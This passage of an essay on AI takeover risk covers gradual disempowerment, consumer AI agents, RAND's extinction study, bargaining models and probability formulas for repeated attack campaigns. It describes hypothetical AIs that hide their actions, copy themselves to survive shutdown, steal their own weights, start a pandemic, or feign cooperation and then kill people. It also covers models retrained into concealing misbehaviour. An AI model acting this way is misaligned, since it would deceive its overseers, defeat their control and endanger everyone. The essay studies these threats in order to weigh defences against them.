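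### Losing control without a battle

People could also hand over control to AI systems that had no plan to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen through ordinary decisions. A company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. A government does the same with its officials. No one has to lie or use force, and each decision may benefit whoever makes it.

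Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them:

- **The economy.** Companies need workers and pay them, and workers spend their wages as customers. If AI did the work and made most of the business decisions, people would have less money and less say over what companies produced.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. One with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. If AI also wrote and interpreted the law, people might no longer be able to follow the rules that governed them.
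- **Culture.** People currently create most of the stories and ideas that spread, and others choose among them. AI systems could come to produce most of this material and learn to exploit human weaknesses in the process.

Losses in one of these areas could lead to losses in the others. People with less income would have less political influence, and so less chance of changing the rules that had reduced their income. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible.

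Legal ownership might not prevent this. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compared people's position to that of a king, who may own everything on paper and still become a figurehead who can do very little. A small human population might nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's, without producing anything or making its decisions. Duvenaud doubted that the machines would necessarily respect those property rights. But he did not think this outcome was certain, because keeping people alive would be very cheap for such an economy.

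Critics have replied that handing over decisions isn't always a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests an AI that shared their aims could run things better and give them more effective control over their situation. The same essay argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave them no time. People would also keep their investment income, and governments could tax what AI earned.

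Those are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable. But the reply about taxes assumes that governments would still act for their citizens even when they no longer needed those citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues question that assumption. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that today's institutions are already poor at noticing and correcting their mistakes. If so, society would be less able to respond than either the critics or Kulveit and colleagues assume.

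In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes each loss lead to further losses, but not feedback that might stop the process, such as protests, new political movements or people refusing to use the technology. Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrived, and development might then change direction or reverse.

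Billions of people would probably resist losing their jobs and influence, but their resistance could fail. It would have to come while governments still needed people's work and support. After that, people would have much less leverage, like workers striking at a factory that can run without them.

### What people delegate today

Some consumers already let AI agents act for them. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting to be asked. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, also works through users' accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada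 had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is 2% to 3% of the two countries' population.

Delegation is also growing quickly among experts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. The share of new mathematics papers on the main preprint site that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% by August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

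None of this means people have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. The difference depends on what the deference leads to, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really the person's own. Someone who lets an agent reorder their groceries, for example, gives up very little.

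A consumer agent needs some of its user's money and legal authority, because its purchases count as the user's own. Each user hands over only a small amount and can disconnect the agent. But if millions of people's agents run on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all. An AI that ran such a service would also already have access to the users' accounts, which an outsider would have to break into one at a time.

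In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should delegate to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect people to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that people should in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

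Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear in his own examples, but much of government consists of tasks such as assessing benefit claims, inspecting buildings and drafting regulations. An AI could take over each of these tasks separately, without anyone deciding that it should govern. This is how the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would transfer power even when people sincerely oppose handing it over.

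### Taking it back

Optimists can reply that people and AI depend on each other. For now, though, AI depends on people much more than people depend on AI. AI systems need people to replace their chips, keep paying for them and supply their electricity, without which they would stop at once. If people disconnected every AI agent tomorrow, many companies would lose money and work more slowly, but most could return to methods they used a few years ago.

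That balance will change as people hand more functions over to AI and find it harder to do without it. AI will also depend less on people as more robots become able to do jobs such as repairing power lines. People keep the advantage as long as they can withstand a break in cooperation for longer than AI can.

Most delegation is also easy to reverse at first. A user can cancel a subscription, and a company can take away an agent's passwords. According to Grace's essay, companies might keep people in important jobs because they can't be sure what an AI system's aims are and may prefer a slower employee they trust. Governments could encourage this by subsidising human work.

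Several things would make a handover to AI hard to reverse. Workers who have been out of a job for ten years forget how to do it, and young people don't train for jobs that no longer exist. A company that went back to human staff on its own would lose business to rivals that didn't, and countries that distrust one another would face the same problem. People who relied on cheap AI services would object to losing them. If AI systems had gained property rights, the courts might defend those rights against the government.

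Institutions could also remove the people who would have to order the reversal. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks like a delay that institutions have good reason to cut. When nobody is left who can challenge a decision, the loss becomes permanent. People may not see that point coming. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as a research priority, so nobody can yet tell a government how much more it can safely delegate to AI.

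The cheapest protection is to keep people who can still do the work, but a company may have too little reason to pay for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an electricity company spends $1 million a year on a crew that can run its grid without AI, and has a 2% chance each year of needing it. If a failure without the crew would cost the company $20 million, the crew saves it an average of $400,000 a year, so the company would save money by dismissing the crew. But if the failure would also cost customers $200 million, the crew is worth an average of $4.4 million a year to the company and its customers combined. A government could require the company to keep the crew and to practise running the grid by hand, and that rule would be easiest to impose before the crew had gone.

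## What counts as winning for each side?

Both players in a chess game try to checkmate each other, and a draw gives each half a point. Handicap results would look different if one side needed only a draw. In Jerusalem, people who received rook odds from Leela won 16% of their games but avoided defeat in 42%. In a contest between AI and humanity, the two sides might need different results, and the lead that people require depends on which result they need.

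### The possible endings

Three of the worst endings are easy to confuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the death of every human being. After an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost all real influence over the future and can't get it back, even if they live in comfort. The table adds some better endings:

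| Ending | Could people accept it? | Could the AI accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| People shut the AI down for good | Yes, though they lose its benefits | No, unless a successor will pursue the same aims |
| Coexistence that leaves people better off than before AI | Yes | Yes, if it needs people, fears them or cares about them |
| Stalemate, in which neither side can defeat the other | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, especially if it expects to grow stronger |
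| Coexistence that leaves people worse off than before AI | Only if fighting would be worse | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Most would not | Yes |
| Irreversible collapse | No | Only if it can run without people |
| Extinction | No | Only if it can run without people |

The last column depends on what the AI wants. A stalemate would frustrate an AI that wanted as many resources as possible, but might suit one that only wanted to finish a long calculation.

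### Control is easier than extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

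Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because there aren't enough to irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease is a more serious threat, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get enormous quantities made without international monitors noticing.

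The team therefore couldn't rule out extinction, but they found that it would be very hard to bring about and wouldn't happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

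Vermeer concludes that an AI without all four would fail, though he thinks that someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods researchers had already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. At that rate of about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, an AI could take control of the world by killing about a million people.

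The bombing of Rotterdam makes conquest look too easy, because Germany had also invaded with an army and was threatening to bomb other cities. But the Dutch had allies abroad who freed them five years later, and there would be no outside allies if an AI controlled the whole world.

An AI that had taken control could also cause extinction later. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI systems win a war with the help of human supporters. They keep the survivors entertained while secretly building an economy that doesn't need people, and then they kill everyone. These systems need the fourth item on RAND's list only long after they have won.

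RAND's study is therefore good evidence that people would be hard to exterminate, but weak evidence about whether an AI could take control. An AI could also take control without causing extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI strong enough to take whatever people produce. If it took everything, people would produce only enough to survive, so it gets more by letting them keep some of what they produce beyond that. This incentive protects people for as long as the AI wants what they produce.

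### Peace on bad terms

Peaceful coexistence could also leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a bargain only has to give each side as much as it would get if the bargain failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI.

In Mohseni's model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, their welfare is

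1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive the resources are. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, a tenth of them is enough to keep people as well off as before.

Now suppose that the AI no longer needs people and doesn't care about them. In a fight, people would lose half of the welfare they had before AI, and the AI would lose 5% of what it could produce with all the resources. The AI will therefore give up as much as 5% of the resources to avoid a fight, and people are better off accepting any share above 3.8% than fighting. Both sides can agree to peace, but it leaves people with only 50 to 62% of their welfare before AI.

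To do better than before AI, people would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of the AI's potential output. Mohseni assumes that this becomes harder as AI grows more capable, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of what the AI can produce. Under that assumption, humanity's resources might be enough to prevent a war but not to secure a good peace.

### Who wins by not losing?

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser, thought the two sides in the Vietnam War also needed different results. The United States was fighting North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south. Kissinger (1969) wrote in *The Vietnam Negotiations* that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses unless it wins.

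The guerrillas had only to outlast the Americans' willingness to fight, as in Mack's account of such wars. Their daily task was also easier, because one raid or assassination could shake public confidence for months. Kissinger thought the South Vietnamese government had to show that it could protect its people, probably well over 90% of the time, while the guerrillas had to show only that they could punish those who cooperated with it.

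An AI that had copied itself around the world would resemble the guerrillas, because people would have to find every copy, while the AI would need only one to survive. But survival would be a victory only for an AI that wanted nothing more. An AI with larger goals would have to grow, because a copy hiding on a few servers controls almost nothing. It also couldn't win by waiting for people to leave, because they have nowhere else to go.

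Humanity resembles the guerrillas in a different way, because people already control the world and succeed in every year that no AI takes it from them. RAND's findings also suggest that people would be hard to eliminate. But their daily task is more like the South Vietnamese government's, since they have to protect power stations, banks and water supplies everywhere.

The side that is content with things as they are has an advantage, because it only needs to avoid defeat. If people have to eradicate an AI that has spread, the AI has this advantage. If the AI has to take control, people have it, but they must keep avoiding defeat for as long as dangerous AIs exist.

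### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

Over a series of attempts, the outcome depends on what the attacker loses by failing. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains that defenders have to protect many weak points, while an attacker needs only one success. A common argument is that this makes the defenders' position hopeless, which may be true of a single break-in.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for instance because people find the AI and shut it down. After any other failure, the attacker is back where it started. The chance of eventual success, E, is therefore

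E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

and solving for E gives

E = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success if p is 0.1% | If p is 1% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | certain | certain |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt is certain to win eventually if it can always try again after failing, but has only about a 2% chance if half of all failures end the campaign. The attacker has about an even chance of winning if the chance of success per attempt and the chance that a failure ends the campaign are small and equal.

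Much of the disagreement about whether people could hold out is about d. Someone who imagines an AI probing networks that nobody is watching will think d is close to zero. Someone who imagines it trying to seize a government will expect a failure to expose the AI, which makes d large. Both can be right, because an AI could probe thousands of networks at little risk but could hardly try to seize a government thousands of times.

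The formula also assumes that p never changes. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the AI's chance next time, an AI that started at 1% would have only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, even if no failure ended its campaign. If the AI learned faster than people did, its chance would rise instead.

Many attacks also have several stages, and defenders need to block only one of them to stop the attack. If an attack has four stages and the AI has a 70% chance of getting through each one, the whole attack works 24% of the time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this point about Sable, the AI that takes over the world in the book's main story. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the AI company or the laboratories might have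 stopped it.

### When a loss is final

Handicap results are usually win rates, which can be misleading when a loss is irreversible. titotal won about 90% of games at queen odds and could start again after a loss. If a single loss ended everything, someone with that win rate would have a 59% chance of surviving five contests and a 12% chance of surviving 20. To have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred contests, people would need a 99.9% chance of winning each one.

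These survival figures assume that each contest is independent and equally dangerous. If the 90% instead reflects uncertainty about whether people's lead is large enough, and the answer is the same every time, five contests would be no more dangerous than one. People could also become safer with experience, but only by learning from contests they had won. If they had a 10% chance of losing the first contest and halved the risk each time, they would have about an 81% chance of surviving them all, however many followed.

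### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people can learn enough in this way. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published, he argues that they have to get an AI's aims right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system able to kill everyone.

Developers can experiment with weaker systems beforehand. But a method that keeps a weak system safe may fail on a stronger one, and some problems may not appear until an AI has a real chance of replacing the people in charge of it. If its aims are wrong at that point, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. Yudkowsky expects that people would solve the safety problem within a hundred years if they could try again after every failure. But he thinks the formula's p will be close to 1 in the first serious attempt, so d will hardly matter.

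Others reply that failed attempts will come first and serve as warnings. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to be fatal. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* adds that slow or uneven progress would leave more time for things to go visibly wrong before people lost control.

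There has been some room for such failures. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. That assessment came before the sudden jump in hacking ability on the Zero Energy network. If other abilities improve as abruptly, little time may pass between the first failed attempt by an AI to take control and the first successful one.

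Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be warnings, but doubt people would use them well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they compare AI developers with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers worked out the probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any visible disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, so people might decide they need a more capable AI to prevent the next disaster.

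*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists what a warning would need to bring about effective action. It would have to come early enough and be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy would have to be ready. A pandemic made with AI's help would be shocking enough, but investigators might never establish where it came from, and governments might respond by using more AI in medicine. Some cyberattacks make little impression. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States and prompted a White House response.

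Those conditions are demanding because they describe an event that would lead governments to restrict AI development. A failed attack could still help people even if no laws changed. A company might switch off the model responsible, fix the weakness it exploited and search for other copies. That would increase d for that model and reduce p for the next one. But if retraining only taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, as in Christiano's example, people would get fewer warnings without being any safer.

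### Stopping more than one AI

Shutting down one AI ends only that AI's campaign. Yudkowsky argues that the knowledge and chips needed to build a dangerous system will keep spreading, so that two years after one developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If each campaign independently had a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 18% for ten campaigns and 64% for 50.

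Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first has a safe and powerful AI would have to use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He uses it only to show how much power the AI would need, not as a recommendation. People might hesitate to build an AI that powerful, since it would be extremely dangerous if its makers were wrong about its aims.

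Yudkowsky and Soares have since proposed an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and end research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus suggests less drastic defences, such as tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and using cheap language models to continuously monitor more capable ones.

A treaty would mainly reduce the number of campaigns, while better defences would make each one less likely to succeed. If there were 50 campaigns, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%. A treaty that prevented nine in ten campaigns would reduce that to about 10%, as would defences that made each campaign a tenth as likely to succeed. Defences would also work against an AI that someone had built in secret despite a treaty, but a treaty could prevent attacks that nobody had thought to defend against.
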